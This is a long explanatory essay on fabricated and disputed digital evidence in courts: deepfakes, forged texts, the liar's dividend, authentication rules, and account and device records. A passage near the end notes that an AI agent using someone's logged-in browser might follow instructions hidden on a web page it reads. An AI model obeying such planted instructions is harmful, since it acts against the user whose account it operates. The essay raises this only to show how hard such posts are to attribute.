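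The authorities later obtained text messages in which Sims appeared to insult him. WFTV, an Orlando television station, reports that officers arrested her while she was at court for a hearing in the battery case. It says the second arrest came weeks after the first and that she spent 24 hours in jail, while *'No one verified the evidence'* (Pradelli and Mettendorf, 2026) says that several months passed and that she spent two days in jail. Both agree that after eight months, prosecutors dropped the charge of violating her bond. She refused a plea deal on the battery charge, and a jury acquitted her in December 2025.

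Sims told WFTV that phone company records showed she had not sent the messages. She also said that a judge had doubted that anyone would knowingly send a text that could get them arrested. The phone records are far better evidence than the judge's reasoning, which is weak because people do break no-contact orders, sometimes in writing.

Nobody has proved that AI was involved. Sims alleges that her former boyfriend used it to make the messages, and he did not respond to Pradelli and Mettendorf's station. LaGrone's *AI-generated fake evidence is landing people in jail* tells a closely matching story about an unnamed woman in the same county, whose former boyfriend denies creating the text. That woman complained that nobody could produce the original message and that "everything was a screenshot." Because prosecutors dropped the charge against Sims, no trial tested who wrote the messages or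 how. A forger would not have needed AI. He could save a friend's number under Sims's name, have the friend send an insult, and photograph the screen.

A no-contact order makes a fake message much more useful to a forger, who no longer has to invent a threat or a confession with details that may give him away. Any message from the accused is an offense, even "hello." In Florida, violating a no-contact condition of pretrial release in a domestic violence case is a crime punishable by up to a year in jail. Officers must hold the accused until a first appearance before a judge, so she is jailed before any judge has looked at the message.

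NBC Miami describes a similar case with no mention of AI. A woman had a restraining order against a man from a dating app. The texts continued, and police arrested him for violating the order. Investigators who then checked the phone numbers and internet addresses say the texts came from the place where the woman was living and from her mother's house.

### An indictment in Texas

Fabricated evidence can get past federal prosecutors too. In January 2026 a judge answering a survey for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules described a confidential informant who had given the government false audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed without giving a reason on the public docket. The details came out only when the informant was sentenced for obstruction of justice in *United States v. Hernandez* on January 21, 2026.

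AI use is not established here either. The survey asked about deepfakes, but the researchers who followed up on the answer described the evidence only as "false" and "falsified." The informant could have staged the scene or edited a genuine recording. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that no public information suggests a forensic examination caught the fake. The researchers' summary omits how the government found out and how long the innocent person stood accused.

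Rule 901 might not have kept this evidence out even at a trial, since a reasonable juror could believe an informant who testified that he was present and that the recording showed what happened. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, told the committee it fears a similar fraud by insiders, who could alter surveillance footage to put an innocent suspect at the scene. It compared this to planting contraband. Sims also wrote to the committee asking for a rule on deepfakes.

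### Why the danger is greatest before trial

Under Rule 1101(d), the federal evidence rules, except those on privilege, do not apply in proceedings such as grand jury proceedings, applications for arrest and search warrants, preliminary hearings, sentencing, and bail decisions. Prosecutors therefore don't have to authenticate anything under Rule 901 at these stages. Many states have similar exceptions.

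Ray Cole denies threatening Nina Marsh. To get an arrest warrant, the police need probable cause to believe he committed a crime, but they do not have to show that he is more likely guilty than innocent. Marsh's sworn account and her screenshot will probably be enough. The magistrate hears only from the police, and Cole may not learn of the warrant until officers come to his door.

A grand jury applies the same standard, and it hears only the evidence prosecutors choose to present. In *Costello v. United States* (1956), the Supreme Court allowed an indictment to rest entirely on hearsay. In *United States v. Williams* (1992), it held that courts may not dismiss an indictment on the ground that prosecutors withheld substantial evidence in the accused's favor. If Cole's lawyer had a phone company record showing that the message came from somewhere else, the grand jury might never see it.

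Cole can have a lawyer speak for him at a bail hearing, but under the federal bail statute, the rules on admissibility at criminal trials do not apply there. A threat carries special weight at the hearing because the judge must consider whether Cole would endanger or intimidate a witness. A fake message can therefore be used both to charge him and to keep him in jail until trial.

Many defendants plead guilty before a court applies Rule 901 to the evidence against them. In *Missouri v. Frye* (2012), the Supreme Court noted that guilty pleas account for 97 percent of federal convictions and 94 percent of state convictions. An innocent person who is offered a short sentence and cannot afford an expert to examine a screenshot may reasonably plead guilty.

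### Judge Schlegel's example

Temporary protective orders are not on Rule 1101's list, and state law governs most of them. Their exhibits largely go unauthenticated because judges often decide on the applicant's papers alone, with nobody there to object. The order then takes effect quickly. California Courts' *Temporary Restraining Order* (2023), the form for civil harassment cases, provides for the order to be entered in a statewide system that the police use. The accused generally has to wait about three weeks for a hearing.

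Scott Schlegel, a judge on a Louisiana appeals court and a former domestic violence prosecutor, has warned about voice cloning. ABA Journal's *Judge discusses dangers of deepfakes at ABA Techshow* (2025) describes a talk in which he played a menacing recording in his own voice and then explained that it was fake. He said that if his wife were angry with him, she could have AI write a threatening script that included the names of their children and pets. In *The Deepfake Dilemma*, Schlegel gives the example of alleged harassing phone calls, which can lead to a protective order or a change in child custody.

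In an NBC News interview that Capra included in an April 2026 memorandum to the rules committee, Schlegel said that his wife has recordings of his voice everywhere after more than 30 years together. He said she could clone it with free or inexpensive software and take the result to any courthouse in the country to request a protective order. "They will sign every single time," he said of the judges, and he would then lose his house, his guns and his pets. Erica Yew, a California trial judge, agreed that forged audio could easily lead to a protective order.

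This is an imagined case, and "every single time" overstates it, because judges do turn some applications down. The clone may also matter less at that first stage than Schlegel suggests. A sworn statement is often enough to get a short-term order, and people could lie in sworn statements long before AI. The recording would do more harm at the later hearing, where he could deny the threat. The judge would otherwise have to choose between two people's word, but his wife, who has known him for decades, could identify the voice on the recording as his.

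Judges can't solve this by demanding forensic proof before they issue a protective order. Someone with a violent former partner may need protection that night, and a phone company may take weeks to answer a subpoena. Criminal charges can wait more often, since the order already protects the applicant. Herbert Dixon, a senior judge in Washington, D.C., told Pradelli and Mettendorf's station that police and prosecutors should check such evidence more carefully before they bring charges. Checking the phone records before the second arrest might have spared Sims the jail time.

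Police sometimes catch a fake at this stage. LaGrone reports that a woman in St. Petersburg, Florida, used AI to create a picture of a man she said had burgled her home and raped her. Police concluded it was all fake. She told them, "I lied about it," and a court later found her guilty. Unlike in the Sims and Texas cases, the use of AI was established.

### How often does this happen?

Nobody has a reliable count of these cases. Yew told NBC News that she knew of no central place where courts could report fabricated evidence, and that she thought such evidence was much more common than public reports suggest. The most systematic figure comes from the federal survey, in which 15 of 931 judges said a party had challenged a recording or image as a deepfake.

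That number counts only challenges, so it excludes every fake that nobody questioned. It also excludes text messages, because the survey covered only video, photographs and audio, and state courts, which handle most protective orders and family disputes. Brinsa cites a Virginia state judge who called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images. Even a dispute that a judge knows about may leave no written record. The researchers found no ruling on authenticity in the Texas case, and they learned of the fabrication only because a judge mentioned it.

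AI-invented legal citations are much easier to count than fabricated messages because anyone can look up a citation and see that the case does not exist. *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, by Heaton, Cleary and Navin, reports more than 350 documented cases in the United States in which people representing themselves cited nonexistent material, and more than 200 instances involving legal professionals. Text messages have no public index, and the only people who know whether one is genuine may be the two who disagree about it.

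The fakes that get caught are probably the more poorly made ones. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing case, the judge noticed a witness's nearly motionless face. Darien left a trail of email and network records. None of these figures would include a more careful forger, or a victim who took a plea deal.

Some reports of fabrication are probably wrong as well. A person who did break a no-contact order has an obvious reason to say that somebody else faked the text. When prosecutors drop the charge without explanation, the public cannot tell whether the accused was framed or the evidence was too weak.

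## How does the possibility of forgery help people deny real posts?

A person who wrote a threat can give the same answer as Melissa Sims, that somebody faked it. In *Deep Fakes*, a 2019 article in the California Law Review, the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the help that guilty people get from the mere existence of convincing fakes. The dividend grows as the public learns about fakes, because people who are taught that recordings can be forged come to distrust real ones too.

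Suppose, for illustration, that everyone falsely accused of writing a post denies it, and so do half of those rightly accused. A denial is then twice as likely from an innocent person as from a guilty one, a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of innocence. If "it was AI" becomes such a good excuse that 90 percent of the guilty deny writing the post, the ratio drops to about 1.1, and a denial is almost no evidence of innocence, even when it is honest.

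The liar gains because jurors raise their estimate of how often people forge messages. If they think 1 denied message in 50 is a fake, they start out 98 percent sure that the one in front of them is real. If news stories persuade them that the figure is 1 in 5, they start at 80 percent, which few people would call proof beyond a reasonable doubt. That doubt is proper if 1 in 5 is about right, and it protects people like Sims. Edward Cheng, an evidence scholar who sees no need for a new rule on deepfakes, expects such estimates to adjust as fakes spread. A liar benefits unfairly when jurors overestimate the rate, or when they apply it to a message that other evidence strongly links to him.

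### Do people believe the excuse?

The main experiments concern politicians. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants saw a report of a real scandal involving a real politician, followed by a response the researchers had written for him. In some versions, he falsely called the story fake and stressed that nobody can tell what is true anymore. In others, he blamed his opponents to rally his own side.

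Both kinds of false claim raised support for the politician among voters in both parties, and they worked better than an apology or silence. They raised support when participants read about the scandal in text, but had little effect when participants watched video of the politician's own words.

Video may no longer offer that protection. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found in an experiment that a politician may succeed in discrediting genuine footage by calling it fake. The older experiments used different material, so the difference in results may not be due to better AI video, which ordinary people could not make at the time. Only repeating the older test with the same clips would settle the question.

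How far any of this carries over to a trial is uncertain. The participants were judging public figures, many of whom they already liked or disliked, and the researchers measured support. A voter can think a story is probably true and still back the politician. A juror also hears from the other side, and that seems to matter: in a further experiment, fact-checking wiped out the politician's gain. On the other hand, most disputed posts are text, the form in which the false claims worked. (The text in these experiments was a news report about a scandal. A screenshot with the defendant's name and face on it may be harder to shake off.)

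Researchers do not seem to have tested directly whether a false claim of AI fabrication sways jurors. The nearest work is a mock trial described in the Academy of Social Sciences' *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*. In September 2023, researchers filmed a fictional criminal trial built around a real video of an airstrike in Yemen, showed the film to mock jurors, and analyzed the language of their deliberations. They studied how lay people weigh footage that bystanders shoot and post online, and did not compare jurors who heard a deepfake claim with jurors who did not.

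### What happens when a party says "deepfake"

False claims that evidence is fake appear to be reaching judges sooner than the fakes themselves. Starling Lab (2026), a Stanford research group that works on verifying digital records, finds that very few deepfakes have turned up in court, but that parties faced with damaging evidence do claim, without support, that it is fake. One reason is that a lawyer who knowingly offers a forged exhibit can lose her license, while questioning the other side's exhibit is less risky because she isn't vouching for any evidence. Emily Hazlett, a litigator interviewed in *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026), similarly says the few Canadian cases so far have mostly been criminal ones in which the accused attacked credible evidence as fabricated.

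Parties in civil cases also raise the possibility of deepfakes. In the January 2026 survey, nine of the 13 federal district and magistrate judges who reported deepfake challenges had seen them in civil cases. In a California lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, whose Tesla crashed while on Autopilot, the family wanted to question Elon Musk about his public statements on the system's safety. Tesla's lawyers replied in 2023 that Musk could not remember the statements and that famous people are often the subject of deepfakes. Judge Evette Pennypacker objected that this reasoning would let famous people say anything in public and never answer for it. She tentatively ordered Musk to give a short deposition on whether he had made the statements. This was a sensible and inexpensive response because it put the question under oath to the one person certain to know.

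Other claims have taken more work to dismiss. The plaintiff in *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026) sued over a scuffle with security guards at a Las Vegas casino. He claimed someone had inserted words he never spoke into the casino's surveillance footage and a police body camera recording, and he pointed to a jolt of 2.44 seconds in the surveillance video. He asked the federal court in Nevada to penalize the other side for tampering. The police department responded with a sworn declaration from its systems administrator, and the casino's owner hired a forensic analyst, who found the files authentic. The judge then watched the footage in private, saw no sign of alteration, and ruled that the plaintiff's personal belief was not enough. Daniel Capra's April 2026 memorandum to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules cites the case as an example of how much effort it takes to dismiss such a claim. That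 is fair, although the plaintiff had at least identified a specific flaw at a specific point in the video.

In *United States v. Martinez* (2026), the defendant said that some of the government's wiretap recordings were altered, fraudulent or AI-generated, and asked to inspect the equipment that had captured them. The federal court in Los Angeles refused because the government could authenticate the recordings under Rule 901(b)(9) by vouching for its system, but said he could still make his arguments to the jury. Capra dislikes this outcome because it lets a bare accusation of manipulation reach the jury.

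The fullest treatment so far comes from an Iowa case, *State v. Amyda*. A woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognized her bedroom, clothing and body, as well as a distinctive tattoo on the man's hand, and identified him as the defendant, Amyda. The police never found the device that made the video and could not trace the video's history. Amyda's lawyer argued that AI might have produced it and pointed to well-known deepfakes. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown 2026) reports that the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the conviction on October 9, 2026. The court held that the woman's testimony was enough for a reasonable juror to find the video authentic, and that speculation about what AI can do did not raise a genuine question about this video.

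Earlier in the year, the Iowa Court of Appeals had ruled against Amyda. It called his theory "bare conjecture" but said that whether the video was a deepfake affected its weight as evidence, so in practice he could still make the argument. His side told the trial jury that the video was fake but offered no support, and he was convicted. One conviction proves little about jurors in general, but it shows that a jury can reject the excuse when a witness gives specific reasons to believe the recording.

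New York's highest court was much more receptive to doubt. In *Matter of M.S.*, a family court case decided 4 to 3 in February 2026, it held that nobody had properly authenticated videos that seemed to show an adult having sex with a child. The majority noted that a person who had held the videos was good with technology. It gave little weight to the match between the room on screen and the real room, because forgers often start from real footage. Judge Singas dissented, arguing that there was no evidence of fakery and that any litigant who "cries 'deepfake'" could now force the other side to hire an expert. The majority was right that a matching room is weak evidence against forgery by someone who has been there. But if such suspicion is enough to exclude a video, a guilty person with a technically skilled relative can benefit from the liar's dividend by having a real video excluded before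 trial.

### What already limits a baseless claim

Judges have several ways to stop a party from raising general doubts about authenticity before a jury, and none of them depends on AI. One is to exclude evidence under Federal Rule of Evidence 403. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), the defense wanted to show jurors how easy it is to fake a text message. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and nearby states, upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the demonstration, which the defense had offered "without any effort to identify a connection to Peterson's case."

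The decision was sound in 2019, when a demonstration might have taught jurors something alarming. It accomplishes less now, because many jurors have made fake images or text themselves, and a judge cannot exclude what they already know. *Peterson* is more useful as a test of relevance. If Ray Cole's lawyer wants to show a chatbot writing threats in Cole's style, a judge should ask what links the demonstration to the message Nina Marsh received. The tablet that Cole lost in the spring, still logged in and holding years of his messages, would be such a link, because the demonstration would then show how someone with the tablet could have written the message.

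Judges can also control what lawyers tell the jury. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a civil case in New York, a defense lawyer told jurors that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured." The defense won, but the trial judge threw out the judgment because the remark was "so unsupported by the record as to affect the integrity of the trial." A prosecutor can't get an acquittal thrown out this way, because the constitutional ban on double jeopardy makes it final even if the defense lawyer won it with an invented story about deepfakes. In a criminal trial, the judge therefore has to stop such an argument before the jury hears it or while the lawyer is making it.

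Parties who falsely disown a genuine item usually risk less than those who offer a fake one. The California judge in *Mendones*, the housing case with the nearly motionless witness, threw out the plaintiffs' entire lawsuit for offering deepfakes. In a federal civil case, Rule 36 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets Marsh ask Cole to admit that a message is genuine. If he refuses and she later proves that it is, Rule 37(c)(2) generally makes him pay what the proof cost her, including her lawyer's fees, unless he had reasonable grounds to think he might win. That exception protects honest mistakes. A criminal defendant need not admit anything. He risks a perjury charge or a longer sentence if he testifies and lies, but not if he stays silent.

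These limits fall mainly on lawyers, and professional rules add similar ones. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid a lawyer to raise a matter at trial unless she reasonably believes admissible evidence will support it. They also let a criminal defense lawyer make the prosecution prove every element of its case. So Cole's lawyer may always argue that the prosecutor has not shown who was holding the tablet. Without some evidence, though, she should not tell the jury that a chatbot wrote the message, because that asserts a fact rather than pointing to a gap in the prosecution's proof.

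### What happens to an honest denial

The same limits could hurt someone who is telling the truth but can't afford an expert. He can still testify, though. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Rock v. Arkansas* (1987) that a defendant has a constitutional right to do so, and "I didn't write that" is evidence from a witness with personal knowledge. Once Cole has said it under oath, his lawyer can argue from it. Facts he can prove for free also help, such as that the tablet was reported missing to the police, that a roommate knew the password, or that a former partner had threatened to get him arrested.

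Testifying can hurt a defendant with a criminal record, however, because Rule 609 often lets the prosecutor tell the jury about his earlier felony convictions, and jurors may hold them against him. If he was framed, he may have to choose between keeping his record from the jury and testifying that he didn't write the message. If he doesn't testify, his lawyer may have no evidence to support an argument that someone else wrote it.

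A harder problem is that people often need some evidence before a court will help them get more. Martinez asked for the equipment, hoping that an inspection would prove his claim, and the court refused. His request may well have been baseless, and police cannot open their wiretap systems to everyone who asks. But an innocent defendant would have made the same request and could have received the same answer. Poor defendants face the same problem when they ask for an expert at public expense. Federal law allows courts to pay for experts that an adequate defense requires, and *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985) gave some poor defendants a constitutional right to a psychiatrist. In *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985), however, the Supreme Court upheld the refusal to provide fingerprint and ballistics experts to a man who had offered "undeveloped assertions" that they would help. Someone who knows only that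 he didn't write a message can offer little more than such assertions. In most civil and family cases, a party has no right to a publicly paid expert.

A hearing doesn't guarantee a fair test either. In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a settlement dispute in a Virginia federal court, the defendant said a recorded phone call was a deepfake of his voice. After a hearing, the court found the recording authentic because a person who knew the defendant's voice identified it, but someone who knows a voice can mistake a good clone for it. The defendant may have been lying, but this method could not have cleared him if he was telling the truth.

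Erica Yew, the California judge who worries about forged audio in protective order cases, sees a risk that the burden of proof will shift without anyone deciding it should, until a defendant has to show that a video is fake. "Are we now having to prove the negative?" she asked. The rulings in *Amyda* and *Martinez* do not formally shift that burden, since the prosecution still had to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, but they do require a person who denies an item to point to something specific about it before a judge will take the denial seriously. That is fair to ask of someone who can examine the original file, the phone or the account logs. It is much less fair to someone who has only a printed screenshot from an accuser's phone, as the woman in Collier County found when nobody could produce the original message. A judge who wants specifics should first let the person denying the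 item see the records that would contain them.

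## How well do account and device records tie a person to a post?

The device that sent the message to Nina Marsh probably stored a copy, the social network logged the account and the connection, an internet provider had assigned that connection to a customer, and Marsh's phone stored what arrived. These records can show which account sent the message, and often from which device and roughly where, but not who was holding the device. They are much harder to fake than a misspelling or a tone of voice.

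### From the device to the household

Most messaging apps keep a database on the phone, with a row for each message that records the text, the time, the account or number at the other end, and whether the message was sent or received. A row on Ray Cole's phone showing a message sent at 9:14 would be strong evidence that the message came from that phone. Phones also log when someone unlocked them and which app was on the screen, so an examiner can check whether the row fits the phone's other activity that evening.

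A social network's records may contain no messages. In *United States of America v. Nathaniel Patrick Azure* (2026), an Eighth Circuit appeal from gun convictions on a North Dakota reservation, an FBI agent got 11 pages of records from Facebook under a court order. They covered three days and included subscriber details and account activity, but no message text. They also included an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, which someone had used to open the account in Azure's name after a shooting. The agent traced it to the home of one of Azure's relatives, near the scene, and used it to test Azure's alibi. The address did not show that Azure himself was using the account, but few other people would both use an account in his name and connect from his relative's house.

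Some sign-up details are stronger evidence than others. Anyone can type Cole's name and birthday. A recovery phone number is stronger evidence if the network texted a code to it and someone entered the code, because that person had access to the phone at the time. A recovery email address can lead investigators to a second set of login records at the email company.

How much an IP address proves depends on who else might have written the message. Say a message came from Cole's home connection, and there is a 70 percent chance he would have used that connection if he wrote it. A stranger would have used it perhaps 1 percent of the time, so against a stranger the likelihood ratio is 70. Cole's roommate would have used it as often as Cole, so against the roommate the ratio is 1 and the address does not help show which of them wrote the message. If the roommate and a stranger are equally plausible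 alternatives, the ratio is about 2.

Investigators can also look up the wrong customer. Providers reassign IP addresses, and some assign one address to many customers at once, so a lookup needs the exact time and sometimes a port number. In Britain, public bodies must report their mistakes to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO). Its *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2024* counts 1,730 reportable errors in a year with 345,567 authorizations to obtain communications data, or 0.5 percent. Most were slips such as a swapped digit, which staff usually noticed before they did harm. The office still regards linking an IP address to a property or person as the biggest risk of a serious error.

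Some of the earlier errors were serious. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* describes a case in which an official requesting a customer's details selected the year 2019 instead of 2018, and police arrested an innocent person. In a case from IPCO's 2017 report, an investigator took the IP address used to open an account and paired it with the time the account was last active, five months later. The Independent reported that errors in 2017 led police to interview or arrest 19 innocent people. The 0.5 percent figure covers many kinds of data besides IP addresses, and it leaves out cases in which police find the right household but suspect the wrong person in it.

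### Who can get the records

Police have the easiest access to these records. Under the federal Stored Communications Act of 1986, they can generally get basic subscriber details with a subpoena, fuller logs with a court order and the text of messages with a warrant. Because companies delete old logs, police can also require a network to preserve an account's records while they seek any of these.

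The Act is much stricter with everyone else. It generally bars a network from giving the contents of private messages to a private party, and it has no exception for a subpoena from a civil litigant or a criminal defendant. The ban covers only contents, so Cole can subpoena the session times and IP addresses for the account that threatened Marsh. He would then need the internet provider to identify the customer, and federal law lets a cable company do that only after a court order and notice to the customer.

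The Act also lets a network disclose messages if the sender or a recipient consents, and many networks let users download their own data. Marsh can export her copy of the conversation, and in a civil case a judge can order Cole to produce his. But if an impostor opened the account, Cole can't log in to it or consent as its user, so he depends on the login records and Marsh's copy.

Criminal defendants have challenged these limits in California. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that the state's supreme court had unanimously required social media companies to turn over public posts when defendants subpoena them. Private messages raise a harder question. In *Snap v. Superior Court* (2024), which arose from a murder charge against Adrian Pina, the California Court of Appeal held that Snap and Meta fall outside the Act's limits because they access and use their customers' information for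 their own business. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked the California Supreme Court to reject that reading, arguing that people can reasonably expect privacy even though the companies have access to what they store. The outcome matters most to defendants who, like Pina, want somebody else's messages. It matters less to Cole, who mainly needs login records, which the Act already lets him seek.

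### What a certificate proves

Network employees rarely testify about these records. They sign certificates instead, and Rule 902 treats certified records as self-authenticating. Under Rule 902(11), a custodian swears that the business made the record at or near the time of the event, from information supplied by someone with knowledge, and kept it as a regular practice. Rule 902(13), in force since December 2017, also covers records that are not business records, such as data on a private phone or computer. A qualified person certifies that an electronic process or system generated the record and that it produces an accurate result. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016), an article in the journal Judicature, gives the example of the log Windows keeps of USB drives plugged into a computer.

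Rule 902(14) covers copies. In the same article's main example, one technician copies a robbery suspect's phone in San Diego and confirms the match with a hash value, and another examines the copy in Atlanta. With a certificate from the first technician, only the second has to testify. The hash shows that nobody altered the copy between the two cities. A second extraction usually won't match the first as a whole, because the data on a working phone keeps changing. Whoever makes the copy therefore has to compute the hash at the time.

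Joseph, in *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence*, says that a certificate should also set out the certifier's qualifications, the process she followed and the substance of what she would say on the stand. He advises giving the other side plenty of notice, since it may need an expert to respond. In criminal cases, the Constitution's Confrontation Clause, which lets defendants cross-examine the witnesses against them, limits how prosecutors can use the certificate. In *United States v. Ramon Palacios*, the Ninth Circuit found that a trial judge had plainly erred by letting one agent paraphrase another agent's certificate about cellphone records for the jury, though it affirmed the judgment.

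None of these certificates shows who wrote a message. The leading case on this point is *USA v. Tony Browne* (2016), decided by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands. Browne used a Facebook account named "Billy Button" to get explicit photographs from an 18-year-old woman and several minors, then threatened to publish them unless the victims met his demands. Facebook supplied five chat logs and a certificate under Rule 902(11). Prosecutors argued that the certificate fully authenticated the chats. Browne argued that nobody had shown he wrote them, and that other people had access to the account and the phone.

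The court rejected the prosecutors' theory. Facebook could confirm that certain accounts had exchanged messages at certain times, but it did not check or rely on what people wrote. Judge Krause compared the certificate to a postal receipt, which shows that someone mailed a letter but is not reliable evidence of what is inside. Browne had forced the woman to give him her password and used her account to approve contact with her friends and ask for their photographs. A certificate for those messages would have correctly named her account, but a reader who relied on it would have mistaken her, one of Browne's victims, for the sender.

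Other evidence showed that Browne had written the "Billy Button" messages. The four participants in the disputed chats described exchanges that matched the logs, and three of them had met "Button" in person and identified Browne in court. Browne admitted that he owned the account and the phone that held the victims' pictures, and he had given investigators the passwords. He claimed that he had lent the phone to others, but "Button" had twice given one girl the number of a second phone, which Browne also admitted owning. That number is stronger evidence than the references in the chats to his street and his work as a plumber, which many people would have known. The court therefore upheld the convictions, although it found that one of the five logs, a chat between two victims, was inadmissible hearsay.

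Federal appeals courts disagree about what a platform's certificate can authenticate. In *USA v. Allen* (2025), the Ninth Circuit accepted a Facebook certificate under Rule 902(11), but only for the technical attributes of the records. Prosecutors still had to connect the messages to Johnathan Allen under Rule 901(a), which they did with a profile photograph that looked like him, his birthday, his phone number and his nickname as a drug dealer, "Ghost." The photograph and birthday alone would not have satisfied the Maryland court in *Griffin*, but an impostor would need to know more about Allen to supply the phone number and nickname.

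Azure also objected that the certificate named a Facebook custodian but gave no way to contact her. The prosecutor answered that police get these documents through a portal and don't choose who signs them. The Eighth Circuit found that any error was harmless and repeated that a platform's certificate is not enough by itself. The objection deserves more attention in private lawsuits, where there may be no agent to testify that the certificate came through an official portal.

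### Proving that the system works

A party can also call a witness to explain the system under Rule 901(b)(9). *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, examines how often this happens. A search of two legal databases for opinions issued between January 1, 2020 and April 1, 2026 found 19 federal cases, 12 civil and seven criminal, with three from appeals courts and 16 from trial courts. Judges found the evidence admissible, or potentially so, in 12 of the 19.

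The party offering the evidence relied on Rule 901(b)(9) in only two cases. More often, the judge mentioned the rule or the other side argued that the proponent should have used it. Thirteen opinions discussed testimony from a witness with knowledge as another route, and five discussed certificates under Rule 902(11) to (14). The sample is small and omits cases in which nobody argued about the point or the judge wrote nothing, but it suggests that lawyers seldom need the rule by itself, even though some judges call it the usual way to authenticate data taken from phones and online accounts.

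The essay mainly criticizes the rule for requiring proof of an "accurate result," which mixes the question of whether an item is genuine with whether it is reliable. In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), a federal court in New York refused to approve in advance spreadsheets of encrypted messages that investigators had allegedly decrypted and organized with AI. The government's certificate did not establish where the information came from or how reliable it was. The essay argues that the ruling confuses two rules. For a disputed message, though, genuineness and reliability overlap, because software that assigns text to the wrong sender produces both an unreliable record and a false attribution.

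### A screenshot against the phone it came from

A screenshot leaves out most of what an examiner would want to check. It may show the name "Ray Cole" without the account number behind it. It has no hidden identifiers, and once someone crops it or sends it through another app, it may not show when it was taken. The Third Circuit counted it in the prosecutors' favor that Facebook had supplied the chat logs directly, because such records are harder to manipulate than printed screenshots.

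An examiner with access to Marsh's phone can look for an incoming message record that matches the screenshot. If there is a record for 9:14 with the same words and the account number of Cole's real profile, the message almost certainly arrived, and the remaining question is who sent it. If the record has a different account number, either an impostor sent the message or Marsh changed a contact's name, for example by saving a friend's number under Cole's name, which a screenshot would not reveal.

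A missing row is harder to interpret. Marsh may have forged the picture or deleted the message, or the app may erase messages automatically. Deleted messages often leave gaps in the numbering of the rows, or fragments that software can recover. Some apps keep most messages on the company's servers, so the phone may never have held a permanent copy. A skilled person can also edit a phone's backup and restore it with an invented row, but records on Cole's devices and at the network, which that person doesn't control, could still contradict it.

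Phone company records are a useful check for ordinary text messages. Someone can make a text appear to come from Cole's number, and it may land in the same thread as his real messages, but his carrier would have no record of sending it. The check fails for iMessage, WhatsApp and other services that send messages over the internet, because the carrier sees only data. A phone bill that doesn't list the message, like the one Melissa Sims said cleared her, can therefore clear someone only if the message is shown to have been an ordinary text.

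Extraction software makes mistakes too. Joseph found that courts treat Cellebrite, a commercial tool, as the police's usual choice for copying phones, and in one California case even the defense expert called it the industry standard. These cases show that the tool is popular, but Joseph warns that "Experts, however, not cases, are the only reliable source of technical information." The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, tests such tools on phones loaded with known data and publishes what each one misses or misreports. Its results apply to particular software versions, phone models and types of data, so they don't give judges one error rate for every phone. In 2021 the developers of the messaging app Signal showed that a specially made file on a phone could take control of Cellebrite's software during a scan and alter its reports. This risk is a reason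 to check the disputed message on the phone itself, or to use a second tool, when a case depends on one row of a report.

The Judicature article gives an example of a tampering claim that an examiner could test. An injured woman says her former husband used Photoshop to put her into a picture of people dancing. She denies being there that day, and the photograph came from his phone. Rule 902(13) requires notice, which gives her time to ask for an examination of the phone before trial.

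### Real logins, wrong authors

The hardest cases arise when every record is accurate but someone other than the account holder wrote the message. *Authentication* recommends asking whether the supposed author knows the password and how many other people know it. Those questions are still useful, but a thief may not need the password. Malicious software can copy the small file that keeps a browser logged in, which lets a thief use the account without signing in. In a SIM swap, a criminal persuades a phone company to move the victim's number to a new phone, then resets the victim's passwords with the codes texted to that number.

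The table sets out what each method tends to leave behind.

| How someone posts as Cole | What the network's records show | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Opens an account in his name | A recent sign-up from a device he doesn't own | The recovery details and IP addresses |
| Steals his password or saved login | His account, often from an unfamiliar place | Security alerts, or sessions in two places at once |
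| Takes over his phone number | A password reset, then a new device | The carrier's record of the SIM change |
| Picks up his phone or old tablet | His account on his own device | Where he was, and what else the user did |
| Misuses an AI agent he has logged in | His account, perhaps on his own device and connection | The agent's history of tasks and instructions |

Cole's lost tablet might help him. Networks often log each device's session separately, so the records could show that the threat came from the tablet, months after he reported it missing. If his phone was in use across town at 9:14, the case against him would be even weaker. If the roommate had the tablet at home, the IP address would be the same as Cole's, and only the session record would suggest that someone else made the threat.

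AI agents, programs that operate a browser or apps for their users, make these records harder to interpret. An agent that posts through Cole's logged-in browser uses his account, his computer and his home internet address, so network records may not distinguish its posts from his. The agent may have followed Cole's instructions, misunderstood them, or followed instructions that someone hid on a web page it was reading. Its stored history, if it keeps one, may show which of these happened, and either side should ask for it early. But if the roommate gave the agent instructions at Cole's computer, the history will look as though Cole gave them.

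## Can writing style show who wrote a disputed text?

Suppose the account records in Ray Cole's case lead only to the apartment he shares with his roommate. The message itself is then the main evidence of which man wrote it. Stylometry is the practice of inferring a text's author from measurable writing habits, such as spelling, punctuation and the use of small words.

An expert's method depends on who could have written the message. If only Cole and his roommate had the tablet, she can compare the message with samples from both men and pick the closer match, which researchers call authorship attribution. This method always picks one of the two, even if a third person wrote the message. If anybody might have written it, she has only Cole's samples and must decide whether he wrote the message, which researchers call verification. For that, she needs to know how similar two unrelated people's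 writing usually is and how much one person's writing varies.

### Counting small words

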